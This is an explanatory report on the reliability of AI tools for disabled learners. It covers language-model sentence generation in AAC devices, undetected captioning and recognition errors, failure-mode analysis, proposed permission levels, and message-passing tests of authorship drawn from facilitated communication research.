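# Safety and reliability of AI assistive technology for disabled learners

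## Disabled learners, assistive technology and what AI adds

Assistive technology is any device or software that maintains or improves what a disabled person can do. In schools it ranges from pencil grips and picture cards to screen readers and tablets that speak. Disabled pupils have used such tools for decades, but many now contain AI. These AI tools draft sentences, transcribe lessons, describe photographs and tutor children, and much of their output is text that no person wrote or checked beforehand. Their safety depends on whether that output is accurate, whether it expresses what the child meant, and whether anyone would notice a mistake.

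US public schools had 7.5 million pupils in special education in 2022–23, or 15% of all their pupils, according to GAO's *Students with Disabilities* (2025), a report from the audit office of the US Congress. Each must have an individualized education program (IEP), a written plan that school staff, parents and sometimes the pupil draw up together. It records what the pupil can do now, sets measurable goals for the year and lists the services the school will provide. The team must consider assistive technology whenever it writes or revises the plan. Auditors visited eight school districts, and staff in all eight named limited knowledge of assistive technology as a key challenge. Some said the technology changed too fast to keep up with.

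### Three pupils

Nell, Tomasz and Kieran are invented, but their situations are common ones.

Nell is six, has cerebral palsy and does not speak. She uses augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), which means ways of communicating that support or replace speech. Some AAC, such as gesture, signing and pointing with the eyes, needs no equipment. Some uses a book or board of symbols. Nell also has a speech-generating device, a device or app that speaks aloud the words or symbols its user selects. Hers is a tablet with a grid of pictures. She touches GRANDMA, then DOG, and the tablet speaks each word. A child who cannot touch a screen may select with her eyes or by scanning, in which the device highlights one row after another, the child presses a switch at the right row, and the device then steps through the items in that row. The person Nell is talking with is her communication partner,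 who often also sets up the device and helps to interpret its output. Using a grid makes Nell divide her attention between the device, her partner and the activity, and *The Effects of Video Visual Scene Displays on the Symbolic Communication* adds that young children can find the usual line drawings hard to interpret.

Tomasz is thirteen and deaf. In class he reads live captions that a speech recogniser makes from the teacher's voice. Some 34 million children worldwide have moderate or worse hearing loss, according to a World Health Organization estimate cited in the OECD's *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support students with special education needs* (2025).

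Kieran is eleven and has dyslexia, so he reads slowly and spells badly, though he has plenty to write about. His writing aid suggests words, takes dictation and rewrites paragraphs on request. Lincoln Daily News' *AI is a game changer for students with disabilities* describes a real pupil in a similar position. Ben, who struggles with writing and organisation, used AI to outline a book report in 15 minutes instead of an hour and a half. He thought letting it write the whole report would be cheating.

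### What a language model does

Large language models change Nell's and Kieran's tools more than any other component. A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to predict and write language. It computes how likely each possible next fragment of text is, adds one of the likely ones, and repeats the process with the longer text. The result is usually plausible, but the model's only information about what the child meant is what the child has typed or selected, plus any context the tool supplies.

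Waller (2018), in *Telling tales*, described the main kinds of older AAC software: phrases that someone has stored under a button, codes in which a short sequence of icons always retrieves the same word, and lists that suggest how to finish a word or which word might come next. Adults usually choose the stored vocabulary, so it isn't purely the child's own. But a person has read every phrase in it, and the same button gives the same words each time. Waller recalled that some therapists and teachers in the 1990s objected even to word prediction, because they felt it put words into children's mouths. That objection is stronger for a tool that proposes whole sentences. The long dispute over facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a person while they spell, shows how hard it can be to settle who wrote a message.

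A language model can turn the same input into different sentences. Many tools choose among likely continuations partly at random, and a change in the preceding conversation can also change the result. Nell's GRANDMA, DOG, SAD might become one sentence on Monday and another on Tuesday. An expert user of an icon code can learn the sequences and stop searching the screen, but someone choosing among generated sentences has to check each one.

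The output can also be fluent and wrong. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2024), in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users*, built a system that expands the first letters of words into whole phrases. When someone types "ishpitb" to mean "I saw him play in the bedroom", one of the suggestions ends in "backyard", which reads just as naturally. In an earlier test of the method, the exact phrase appeared among the top five suggestions 48–77% of the time when the model had the preceding conversation to work from. In the remaining cases, the user had to notice that none of the five was quite right.

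The output can also change when the supplier updates the model. A stored phrase stays the same until somebody edits it, but a supplier that runs a model on its own servers can replace that model overnight, and last term's test results are then for a different tool. Schools also do not always choose when AI is added to their tools. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a survey report from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US civil liberties group, found that 24% of teachers had seen AI added automatically to an education tool they already used.

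### Four jobs for AI

AI tools for disabled learners fail in quite different ways, so it helps to sort them by what they do for the child rather than by diagnosis or technology.

| Job | Examples | What an error does | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express the child's meaning | Sentence drafting on a speech-generating device; a writing aid | Other people believe the child said something she did not mean | The child, if she can understand the output and object to it |
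| Interpret the child | Recognition of unclear speech; scoring of reading aloud | Adults or software act on a wrong account of the child | An adult who knows the child well |
| Convey the lesson | Captions, image descriptions, simplified text | The child learns something the teacher or textbook never said | Someone who has both the original and the output |
| Teach | Tutors, adaptive exercises | The child practises the wrong thing, or the tool does the work for him | A teacher who checks the skill separately |

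One product can do several of these jobs. The OECD describes KOBI, a reading app for pupils with dyslexia that recognises speech as the child reads aloud, gives feedback and adjusts to the child's pace. KOBI both interprets and teaches, so if it misrecognises a correctly read word, its feedback corrects a mistake the child did not make. Kieran's writing aid helps him express his meaning when he dictates a history essay, but in a spelling lesson its suggestions may supply the spellings he is supposed to be learning.

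### The speed gap

Much of the demand for AI in AAC comes from the gap between the speed of speech and the speed of AAC. Waller gave speaking rates of 125 to 185 words per minute, compared with about 2 for AAC users who rely on scanning and 8 to 10 for those who select items directly. Abbreviations and word prediction raise the rate only to between 12 and 18. Other sources give different gaps, largely because they cover different access methods. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, compared speech at over 150 words per minute with text-based AAC, which can be as slow as 2. Cai and colleagues compared speech at up to 190 words per minute with eye-gaze typing, which is usually below 10.

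A ten-word sentence takes four seconds at 150 words per minute, one minute at 10 words per minute, and five minutes at 2. Waller noted that a pause of more than three seconds is awkward, so a child who composes word by word has usually lost her turn before she finishes. People also cite slowness as a reason for abandoning AAC devices.

Word prediction saves typing one word at a time. Language models could predict a whole utterance, which Frisch and colleagues call the "holy grail" of AAC interfaces. In simulations by Cai and colleagues, a model given the first letter of each word and the earlier conversation found about two thirds of the turns in a set of short dialogues. Without the earlier conversation, it found roughly half as many. Two eye-gaze users with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively takes away movement and speech, then wrote 29–60% faster with this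 approach than with conventional suggestions.

That gain matters to people whose eyes are strained by every keystroke, but it closes little of the gap, since a 60% improvement on 10 words per minute yields 16. We can also infer little from it about Nell, because the two users could spell and could tell "backyard" from "bedroom". Waller cited an estimate that up to 90% of people whose complex communication needs date from birth struggle to acquire functional literacy. A child in that position cannot type initials and may not be able to read the suggested sentences. Frisch and colleagues suggest many further uses of AI in AAC, from cameras that supply context to predictions that lengthen as the user tires, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated their proposals with AAC users. They also point out that speed doesn't help if the text is not what the user wanted to say, and that a wrong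 guess by the AI lowers accuracy just as a typing slip does.

### How widely pupils use AI

Disabled pupils in the US were more likely than other pupils to use AI chatbots in the 2024–25 school year, according to a survey by Laird and colleagues. Of the 394 pupils with an IEP or a 504 plan (a plan of support under a separate disability rights law), 73% had held back-and-forth conversations with AI, and 50% did so at least weekly. Among the 632 other pupils, the figures were 63% and 30%. The question covered chatbots used for any purpose, including companionship and advice, so the figures don't measure how many pupils depend on AI to speak, read or follow a lesson. Even so, a school that has approved no AI tool for its disabled pupils should not assume they use none.

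Some special education teachers also use AI to help develop the individual plans that determine which assistive tools a pupil gets. Michigan Public (2026) reported from the same survey that 57% had done so, up from 39% a year earlier. Laird and colleagues note that the wording of the question changed slightly between the two years, which may account for some of the rise.

Counts of specific assistive tools are harder to find. The OECD says that KOBI entered general classrooms across Slovenia in 2024 with support from the education ministry. It also warns of substantial gaps in the evidence on AI's benefits and harms for pupils with special needs.

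### Errors that nobody notices

All school software makes mistakes, but somebody usually notices them. An undetected error is a mistake by the tool that neither the learner nor anyone nearby is in a position to notice. Suppose Tomasz's biology teacher says "meiosis" and the caption reads "mitosis". A hearing classmate with the captions on would notice the mismatch at once, but Tomasz has only the caption, which makes sense as written, and the teacher is facing the class, not the screen.

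Research with blind and low-vision people gives the best measure of the problem, because they often use AI to describe things they cannot check by eye. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), 12 participants tried to spot an object recogniser's mistakes. They changed the angle, the background and the size of the object in the picture, but identified only half of the errors and did not improve significantly when they repeated the task. Pupils may catch fewer errors than these participants, who knew to look for them and had no lesson to follow at the same time.

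Users' confidence in an output is a poor guide to whether it is correct. *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can* (2026) cites earlier work in which blind and low-vision participants who believed a recogniser was right were almost as certain of its wrong outputs as of its right ones. Prior knowledge of the subject does help. One interviewee in *More Than Just Access* (2026) used such knowledge to catch a wrong measurement that the system had given without warning, but pupils are still acquiring that knowledge. Experienced users also sensibly compare several apps' results for the same image, though few children could keep this up during a lesson.

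Even when a learner notices an error, someone has to report it. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) tended to blame themselves when the model failed, as if they had taken a bad photograph. A child who has been told for years that he gets things wrong may be even more likely to blame himself, and then the school never finds out about the fault. Nell would also have to report the problem on the same device that is failing. Staff and pupils are not well prepared to help either. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, only 14% of teachers and 14% of pupils had received guidance on what to do when an AI tool seems to give wrong or biased results.

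Fluency makes this worse because it gives the listener less reason to check the meaning. When Nell's tablet speaks only the words "grandma, dog, sad", her teacher knows that she is guessing at the meaning, so she asks whether Grandma is sad and whether it is Grandma's dog. If the tablet says "Grandma is sad because her dog died", the teacher says how sorry she is, and the conversation moves on from something Nell may never have meant.

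Many pupils have no other way of communicating that would expose the mistake. Kieran can explain aloud what he meant to write, but the GAO auditors heard of a pupil with cerebral palsy who had lost the mobility to type and now used an eye-controlled device to communicate. Most AAC users keep some simpler method, such as a paper board or a signal for yes and no, and Waller observed that in practice people tend to rely on these. Such methods work well for rejecting a wrong sentence, if somebody stops to ask, but much less well for supplying the right one.

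Finally, many of these children are still learning language, and they learn it partly from the tool. About 30 to 40% of young autistic children with little or no speech still have fewer than 20 spontaneous words when they enter kindergarten, according to *Predictors of Communication Skills Following a Peer Partner Intervention*. New words come a few at a time. Emmet, a child in *Play-Based Naturalistic Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC) Intervention*, added an average of 1.3 new words per session at first and 2.8 once his educators were using the full programme. Waller cites evidence that hearing a device speak helps language and literacy develop, so Nell might learn from a well-formed sentence that matches what she meant. If the sentence doesn't match, it pairs her symbols with the wrong meaning, and at six she has little other language to check it against.

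## Deciding what the AI may do for a particular learner

A school that buys Nell a tablet with sentence generation must decide which device suits her and which of its AI functions staff should switch on. Special education's established methods for choosing a device start from the child and the task. They were not designed for language models, but the decision about AI functions should start the same way.

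### SETT and feature matching

One common method for school teams is the SETT framework, which stands for student, environments, tasks and tools. Zabala (2005), in *Using the SETT Framework to Level the Learning Field*, set out the questions that teachers, therapists, parents and the pupil answer together, in this order:

1. **Student.** What does the pupil need to do that she cannot yet do independently? What can she do already, and what interests her?
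2. **Environments.** How is the room arranged, what equipment do other pupils use, what support do pupil and staff have, and what do the adults expect of her?
3. **Tasks.** Which specific activities would move her towards the goals in her IEP, or let her take part?
4. **Tools.** Could she make reasonable progress without assistive technology? If not, what would a useful set of devices, services and training be like?

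The team suggests products only at this point. It picks the most promising for a trial in the pupil's ordinary surroundings, writes down what should change, and collects data. Zabala urged anyone who thinks of the perfect product early to keep quiet about it, because once someone names a product the discussion turns to its merits. Families often buy a device and an app first and seek professional help later, which rarely works, according to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site.

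In Nell's case, "communicate better" is too vague to be a task, but "tell the class her news on Monday" is specific enough. *The SETT Framework and Evaluating Assistive Technology Remotely* (Hollingshead, Zabala and Carson) recommends breaking each task into steps, since a pupil may need support with only one of them. Perhaps Nell knows what she wants to say and finds GRANDMA and DOG quickly, but the class moves on before she finds SAD. A better page layout or a more patient teacher might solve that just as well as a sentence generator.

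Therapists then use feature matching to compare the child's abilities with what each device offers. UW Health's *AAC Feature Matching Overview*, from a University of Wisconsin clinic, covers symbol type, vocabulary organisation, voice, selection method, display, portability, and practical matters such as charging and repair. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AAC Feature Matching Overview*, the team should consider at least three options. The team may not be able to judge success at the first assessment, and the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association's guide, *Augmentative and Alternative Communication (AAC)*, treats evaluation as continuing after the child has a device.

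Some teams compare apps by adding up ratings. One rubric listed in the University of Vermont's *Device Assessments*, for example, scores an app from 1 to 5 on each feature. Totals can mislead when one feature is essential. Over ten features, an app with nine fives and a one gets 46, and an app with ten fours gets 40. If the one is for a selection method the child physically can't use, she can't use the app with the higher total.

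The Wisconsin list includes word prediction but not generated sentences. For a device with a language model, a team should also ask:

- Can staff turn off each AI function separately?
- Can the child see or hear a draft before anyone else does?
- Can she reject it with one action and have her own symbols spoken instead?
- Does the device record both what she selected and what it said?
- Can the school postpone a change of model until it has tested the new one?

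### How AAC professionals choose

*Finding the best fit* (Webb, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) studied these decisions with a discrete choice experiment, a survey in which people choose repeatedly between invented options so that researchers can estimate how much each feature matters to them. The 155 participants all helped to choose AAC systems for children in the UK, where about 800 people do such work. Each participant read short descriptions of three children and, four times for each child, chose one of three systems. The children differed in language, experience with AAC, motivation and expected progress. The systems differed in ready-made vocabulary, consistency of layout, organisation, number of words and type of symbol.

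Changing the description of the child could reverse a preference. One child had delayed language, no AAC experience and no apparent motivation, and was expected to lose skills. For that child, the odds of choosing a vocabulary of more than 1,000 items over one of up to 50 were 0.395, or about four choices of the larger vocabulary for every ten of the smaller. Another child understood more than she could express, already used AAC for a range of purposes, was motivated and was expected to progress. For her, the odds of choosing the larger vocabulary were 22.5 to 1. Of all the features, expected progress had the most influence (38%) and language ability the least (12%).

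Webb and colleagues found this flexibility encouraging but suggested that some participants may have believed, without good grounds, that motivated children cope better with complex systems. The experiment measured preferences and did not follow any child to see whether the choice worked. It also left out the child's own wishes, and real teams usually decide together.

Before choosing sentence generation as the ambitious option for a keen child with a good prognosis, the team needs to test directly whether she can recognise a wrong sentence today. They can't infer this from a forecast that she will progress.

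### Fitting continues after the choice

*Appropriateness and Impact of a Vocal Cord Vibration Switch for Children* (Mumford, Guerriere and Chau, 2026) describes a two-year study of three children learning to use the Hummingbird, a neckband sensor that lets a child operate a computer by humming. The Hummingbird contains no language model, but the study shows how much adjustment a device can need after a team has chosen it. The children, Eve, Jameel and Zach, were five to seven years old at the start. Each had about ten hours of individual training over 10 to 20 weeks, built around activities the child liked, and the researchers also trained school staff. In the second year, the researchers only checked whether the children still used the switch and repeated some of the measurements.

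Each child needed something different. Jameel's family had limited his use of the switch because his toddler sibling pulled at the wires, and he used it more once he had a wireless version. He also found humming easier when he combined it with eye gaze. Zach had seizures and slept badly. He answered in two or three seconds when rested but took 15 when tired, so a test on a bad day underestimated what he could do. Eve loved to sing, which set off the switch by accident, so the adults working with her turned it on only when offering her a choice.

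The researchers measured the switch's sensitivity, which is the share of intended sounds it detects, and its specificity, which is the share of unintended sounds, such as coughs, that it ignores. Midway through the study, Zach's switch had a sensitivity of 0.9 but a specificity of only 0.5, so it responded to half of his unintended sounds. By the final assessment, its specificity was 0.9.

All three children were still using the Hummingbird in the second year, but Eve's results were mixed. Her teacher reported that the switch worked every time and took less effort than her old button. But Eve used it for 75 to 120 minutes a week, compared with 420 for the button, and her mother's score for its effect on family life barely changed, from 49.1 to 49.6 on a scale of 13 to 91. The study had three children and no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of the switch from the effects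 of training, attention and two years of growing up.

Eve had a suitable switch, but the adults also had to work out when it should be on. A team has to make the same decision about AI functions, and to do that it has to know what happens when they go wrong.

### Listing and rating the failures

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from the aerospace and car industries, and hospitals also use it. A team with varied expertise draws the process as a flowchart and lists the ways each step can fail, with causes and effects. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes how the team then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, on severity (how bad the result could ultimately be), probability (how likely the failure is) and detectability (how likely someone is to notice it). Failures that are harder to notice get a higher detectability score.

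Using a sentence generator involves roughly these steps: the child selects symbols, the device registers them, the model drafts a sentence, the device speaks it, and a listener interprets it and acts. At each step, the team can ask what would happen if the result were wrong, late, missing, or more than the child asked for.

When people list what could go wrong, they can easily forget cases where an expected result doesn't happen. Shebl and colleagues compared two hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with 22 incidents that staff had reported. Neither team had listed omitted doses, the most common type of incident, which accounted for seven of the 22. The equivalent in AAC is a message that a child gives up trying to send, which may leave no trace. Parents and classroom assistants should therefore help to write the list, along with the child where possible.

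An AI tool also has causes of failure that a paper board lacks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) includes hallucination, in which a model invents content; automation bias, people's tendency to trust automated output; and weak control over changes to the system. Even a careful list will be incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that classical risk assessment assumes people can mostly specify failures in advance, while language models can fail in ways that hide the error. The team should add to its list after every trial and incident.

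### Why the scores should not be multiplied

In standard FMEA, the team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number and deals with the highest numbers first. Shebl and colleagues object that the scores are ordinal, meaning they rank failures but do not measure the distance between them. Multiplying the scores assumes that a severity of 8 is twice as bad as a severity of 4, when the scale shows only that it is worse.

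Multiplying the scores can give arbitrary results. Scores of 3, 8 and 8 for severity, probability and detectability give 192, and so do 8, 3 and 8, although the second failure is far more serious. Raising severity by one point adds 64 to the first result and 24 to the second.

Even the ranking can depend on how the team numbers its categories. Suppose the team scores severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores. A failure that endangers a child, happens rarely and is unlikely to be noticed gets 3 × 1 × 3 = 9. A failure that spoils a lesson, happens often and is sometimes noticed gets 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, so it ranks first. If the team instead numbers the severity levels 1, 2 and 5, their order and the team's judgment of each failure stay the same, but the dangerous failure now gets 15 and ranks above the other, which still gets 12.

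The practice continues nonetheless. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* (Färlin-Helin, Suominen and Tuominen, 2025) reviewed 18 studies from children's hospitals, all of which reported a risk number or a similar classification. The studies used different scales and different thresholds for high risk, such as 30 in one study and 212.5 in another.

A safer approach is to keep the three ratings separate and apply a rule to them. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which adapts FMEA to AI agents, still multiplies the ratings but sends the most severe failures to a human reviewer. A suitable rule for schools would keep the AI function off for any kind of message where a failure could do grave harm and people are unlikely to notice it, however rare the failure seems. This rule depends only on the order of the categories, so giving them different numbers in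 the same order cannot change the outcome.

### A report of pain

Rosa, another invented pupil, is nine. She has cerebral palsy and wears leg splints. Her tablet expands symbols into sentences using the preceding conversation. On Monday morning her teacher asks the class about the weekend. Rosa touches HURT and LEG because a splint is digging into her skin. The tablet expands this to "I hurt my leg at the weekend." Her teacher hopes it is better now and turns to the next child, so the splint stays on until bedtime.

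Rosa's team might rate this failure and some others as follows. The likelihoods are guesses until someone tests the device with her own messages.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Chance that someone notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present pain becomes past pain | Grave: the injury gets worse | Occasional | Low: the sentence fits the conversation |
| The sentence adds a detail she did not choose | Moderate: adults believe something false | Frequent | Low at school, higher at home |
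| The sentence asks for the wrong drink | Minor | Occasional | High: she pushes the drink away |
| The connection fails and the tablet is silent | Grave if she is in pain | Occasional | High only if someone is watching her |

Under the rule, the altered report of pain alone means the tablet may not expand such messages and speak them immediately. Two safeguards could change its rating.

Suppose first that the tablet plays each draft quietly to Rosa, and she can reject it. The harm from a wrong message is just as serious, but fewer wrong messages reach the teacher, so the likelihood falls from occasional to rare. That holds only if Rosa understands the difference between "my leg hurts" and "I hurt my leg at the weekend", and is willing to say no to the device. If she accepts whatever it offers, the rating does not change. The teacher is no more likely than before to notice a wrong draft that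 Rosa has accepted.

A low-tech board can help people notice a wrong sentence after the tablet has drafted it. Rosa's board has an outline of a body, pictures for "now" and "before", and a yes and a no. After any message about pain, her teacher holds it up and asks where it hurts and whether it hurts now. The tablet still drafts as many wrong sentences, but the chance that someone notices rises from low to high, provided the teacher asks every time and the board is within reach. *Fostering inclusion in clinical and research procedures in autistic youth* describes similar pictures for the sensations that brain stimulation can cause, which let children report how they feel instead of leaving adults to infer it. Rosa can also use the board when the tablet isn't working. If she cannot point, her teacher can offer the choices one by one while she signals, as ASHA's guide suggests for such times.

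Invented figures can illustrate what the two safeguards might achieve together. Suppose the tablet alters 50 of every 1,000 reports of pain. If Rosa rejects four in five of the wrong drafts, the tablet speaks 10 altered reports. If the teacher's check with the board then catches nine in ten of those, one remains. With the board alone, five would remain. The figures can be multiplied because they represent measured proportions rather than ordinal scores, but the calculation also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. That assumption may not hold, because if Rosa confuses "now" with "before", she may accept the wrong sentence and then point to the wrong picture.

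Another, simpler remedy is to exclude words about pain from sentence generation. The tablet then says "hurt, leg", and the teacher has to ask what Rosa means.

### Three levels of permission

The scale proposed here follows from this analysis, but nobody has yet tested it in schools. Below its first level, the device speaks exactly the words or symbols the child selects. Every child keeps that option whatever the test results, because ASHA advises that people who use AAC should always have access to their communication tools.

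| Permission | What the AI does | Evidence required first |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a word | Offers words, and the child selects each one | She picks the word she means wherever it appears in the list; prediction saves her time or effort; it does not replace a skill she is supposed to be learning |
| Offer a sentence | Drafts a sentence, which nobody else hears until the child accepts it | She accepts right drafts and rejects wrong ones, including wrong drafts about serious matters; rejecting takes no more effort than accepting |
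| Speak without confirmation | Expands her selection and speaks it at once | A low error rate over several hundred of her own messages, with her meaning confirmed in another way; any mistake would do only minor harm, and people would probably notice it |

Word prediction needs the least evidence because the child still chooses every word. For Kieran, the main risk is to his spelling, which his teacher can check with a short test with prediction turned off.

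Before letting the AI offer whole sentences, the team needs to apply the two measures from the Hummingbird study to the child's choices, scoring right and wrong drafts separately. A single percentage could hide the fact that a child accepts everything, which would give a perfect score on right drafts and zero on wrong ones. Testers should include deliberately wrong drafts and change the order of the options. Even the professionals in the UK experiment chose the left-hand system 37.6% of the time and the right-hand one 29.2%, although the positions were random. Testers also need to rule out help from the adult beside the child.

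Letting a device speak without confirmation requires much more data. If the device makes no errors in 300 messages, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 100, at the usual 95% confidence level. That may be good enough for choosing a song. But a child who reports pain once a week would take nearly six years to produce 300 messages about pain, so a school cannot gather enough evidence to let the device expand and speak those messages unconfirmed.

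These requirements prevent slow communicators from communicating faster, which is a real drawback. When Nell loses her turn, or her teacher guesses wrongly from three words, the analysis should count that as a failure of the device without AI. If a trial shows that listeners misunderstand her own symbols more often than the drafts she accepts, that is evidence for using the drafts. A teenager who reads well and understands the risk may also reasonably choose a faster setting than his school would choose for him.

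Teams should grant permission for each task or kind of message, not for the child as a whole. For Nell, the AI might offer sentences for her weekend news, choose songs without confirmation, and never expand messages about pain or refusal. Hollingshead and colleagues advise recording in the IEP any assistive technology a pupil requires, even a built-in feature of an ordinary device, and teams could record the AI permissions beside it. They also say that teams evaluate these needs at least once a year. An AI function needs another review whenever the supplier changes the model or the child starts using it for something new.

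## Who wrote the message: the evidence from facilitated communication

An adult who sits beside a child while the child selects symbols or spells can influence the message without either of them noticing. Most of what researchers know about this comes from facilitated communication, a family of methods in which a helper touches the person, holds the letter board or prompts while the person spells. Disputes over these methods led to a simple test of authorship, meaning whose intention and choice of content a message expresses. Schools can adapt this test to sentences that a language model drafts.

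### From guided hands to letter boards

Rosemary Crossley pioneered facilitated communication in Australia, and in the early 1990s it spread to the United States, where Syracuse University became a centre for training. In the original form, the helper steadies the person's hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder while the person points to letters. According to *Perspective*, an account sympathetic to the method, the aim was to withdraw this support as the person became more proficient.

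Families were astonished when children with little or no speech, many of them diagnosed with severe intellectual disability, began to produce full sentences. Douglas Biklen, the method's best-known American advocate, and his colleagues described 22 such people in 1991. They took odd typing errors, phonetic spellings, unusual phrases and facts that the helpers apparently did not know as signs that the writers were choosing their own words. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, reply that guided typing could produce the odd errors and phrases. Facts the helpers did not know would be much better evidence, but nobody had controlled what the helpers knew.

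Soma Mukhopadhyay developed the rapid prompting method for her son. According to ASHA's 2018 position statement, *Rapid Prompting Method*, the instructor holds up a letter board and prompts by voice, touch or sound, such as tearing paper, but usually leaves the pupil's hand alone. Pupils start by choosing between two written answers and work up to spelling their own. Spelling to Communicate is a closely related method. Proponents insist that both are quite unlike facilitated communication because nobody moves the speller's hand. They also describe rapid prompting as a way of teaching new skills, whereas supporters of facilitated communication claimed that it released skills people already had.

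Use of these letter-board methods is growing. A website critical of them lists more than 100 clinics and schools that teach them, according to The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods*. In January 2026 the US health secretary appointed several advocates of the methods, including two nonspeaking people, to the federal committee that coordinates autism research.

### Cueing without knowing it

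Critics think the helper supplies the words without realising it. They attribute this to the ideomotor effect, in which a thought produces small movements the person does not consciously intend. Suppose the helper expects the word "dog". After the pair reach D, she thinks of O and her hand presses slightly towards it. The child's hand follows, but she feels as if the child moved first. Saloviita and colleagues mention spiritualist sessions as a similar case. When the helper holds the board instead of the child's hand, the board can drift towards the child's finger, or the child can learn to respond to a slight tilt or a change in the helper's voice.

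This explanation doesn't require helpers to be dishonest. Janyce Boynton, a former helper who is now a critic, has written about discovering that she had been the author of the messages. Schlosser and Prabhu (2024), in *Interrogating Neurotypical Bias in Facilitated Communication*, describe her analysis of a filmed interview in which the letter board happened to be transparent. The helper repeatedly called out letters that the speller had not selected, which nobody watching from behind an ordinary opaque board would have known.

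If the helper cannot feel whether she or the child is directing the movement, even her honest account does not establish who wrote the message. Neither does the child's answer when it comes through the same helper.

### How the message-passing test works

In a message-passing test, the person must convey information that the helper does not have. It goes like this:

1. The testers choose a child and a helper who already write well together, and familiar things for the child to name.
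2. They show the child a picture, word or object that the helper cannot see. A screen can hide it, or the helper can close her eyes or leave the room.
3. In some trials they show the helper the same item, in others a different one or nothing at all.
4. The pair spell the answer in their usual way, with the usual support.
5. Someone who does not know what the helper saw compares each answer with the child's item.

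The comparison between trials matters more than the score on any one kind.

| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Right answers whether or not the helper knows the item | The child is writing |
| Right answers only when the helper knows the item | The helper is supplying the content |
| The answer names the helper's item and not the child's | The same, with the source in plain view |
| Wrong answers even when the helper knows the item | The task or the day was unsuitable, so the test settles nothing |

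A short test can be enough to show who wrote the message. If a child can name familiar pictures correctly 80% of the time, her chance of getting ten in a row wrong is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If nerves halved her success rate to 40%, the chance would still be only about six in a thousand. This calculation assumes the trials are independent, but a child who freezes will fail all ten. Testers can check for freezing by mixing in trials where the helper sees the same picture as the child, because a frozen child should fail those too.

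### The first large surprise

Clinical staff at the O.D. Heck Developmental Center in New York State began using facilitated communication in 1991 and had 25 autistic people typing with help. Douglas Wheeler and three colleagues then tried to validate the method and published their results in 1993. They expected to find at least some proof that the messages were real, according to *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, a detailed account on a critics' website.

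The researchers chose nine committed helpers and 12 autistic participants who could all apparently type whole words with help. Nine of the participants regularly produced full sentences or long conversations. The helpers let participants get used to the room, kept sessions short and offered breaks. Every participant gave consent through facilitated typing, but since nobody had yet verified the typing, the researchers also obtained permission from parents, guardians or a consent committee.

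A screen kept each person's picture out of the other's sight. In some trials only the participant saw a picture, and the pair typed with or without physical support. In others both saw pictures, either the same or different. In one example from Schlosser and Prabhu, the participant saw a piano, the helper saw sneakers, and the pair typed "sneakers". Judges unfamiliar with the method scored the answers. The critics report that none of 180 trials produced a clearly correct answer for the participant's picture. That total presumably excludes the trials in which both saw the same picture, since pairs named those pictures correctly.

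The failures devastated the helpers. Pairs kept typing, but what they typed was unintelligible, matched the helper's picture, or was a real word unrelated to the participant's picture.

### Eleven children in Finland

Advocates could still say that researchers had picked the wrong people, so Saloviita and colleagues tested every regular user in the only two schools known to use the method in a Finnish city of about 200,000 people. The 11 children were between seven and 15 and had used it for one to three years. All had been diagnosed with autism, Down syndrome or severe to profound intellectual disability, but staff considered six of them intellectually normal or even superior based on their facilitated writing.

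The school's own speech therapist ran the tests, mostly in her usual room. The schools chose their most successful helpers to take part. The therapist used no screens, but held the items out of the helper's sight or asked her to close her eyes, and stopped whenever anyone seemed tense. She accepted rough spellings and near synonyms because advocates had suggested that autistic people struggle to find an exact word under pressure.

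The pairs got 81 of 100 items right when the helper knew the answer, but three of 190 when she did not, and two of those three were only partly right. One of the three was "pocketknife". The helper had seen that object earlier, and the pair had just typed the same word for a ball.

The wrong answers are the most revealing because they often matched what the helper had been given. In one task, the child saw a sleeping rabbit while the helper had only the word "sleeps". Four answers mentioned sleeping and four mentioned a girl, including one about a girl asleep in bed at night. None mentioned a rabbit. In a reading task, the helper's word appeared in 35 of the 72 answers where the child had read something else.

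The therapist also asked the children to spell their own names while the helper's eyes were closed, and none could. She then quietly turned the paper keyboard face down, and seven of nine pairs kept tapping on the blank side.

Nobody in the study independently checked that the therapist followed the procedure each time, and helpers who were supposed to keep their eyes closed could have peeked. But peeking would have produced more right answers, so it cannot explain the failures.

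Despite these results, the children could still have had things to say. Eight of the ten pointed without help to every picture the therapist named. Two could write short words alone, and facilitation made their writing worse. One boy wrote his name correctly with a pen, but it came out as "gåujy" with a helper whose eyes were closed. A girl looking at a picture of a teddy bear eating honey typed those words on her own, missing only a space, but typed nonsense when a helper guided her.

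One of the two schools dropped the method after hearing the results. The other carried on as before.

### Does testing make people fail?

Advocates argue that tests make spellers anxious and so more likely to fail, and some call testing unethical. Jaswal, Wayne and Golino (2020), in *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*, add that nonspeaking children may find a message-passing test unusually hard because it requires them to tell adults things the adults do not know. Speaking children get years of practice at this, but nonspeaking children get almost none, and even their spelling lessons use material that the helper knows.

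Both objections are reasonable, and testers should address them by using a familiar room and practising the task first. But they don't explain the results well. In the Finnish reading task, four items on which child and helper had the same words were mixed in with 11 on which they had different words. Neither could tell which kind of trial they were in, so anxiety should have affected both kinds. The pairs got 64% of the shared items right and 3% of the others. Anxiety or inexperience might explain blank or confused answers, but not why the helper's word appeared in the child's answer.

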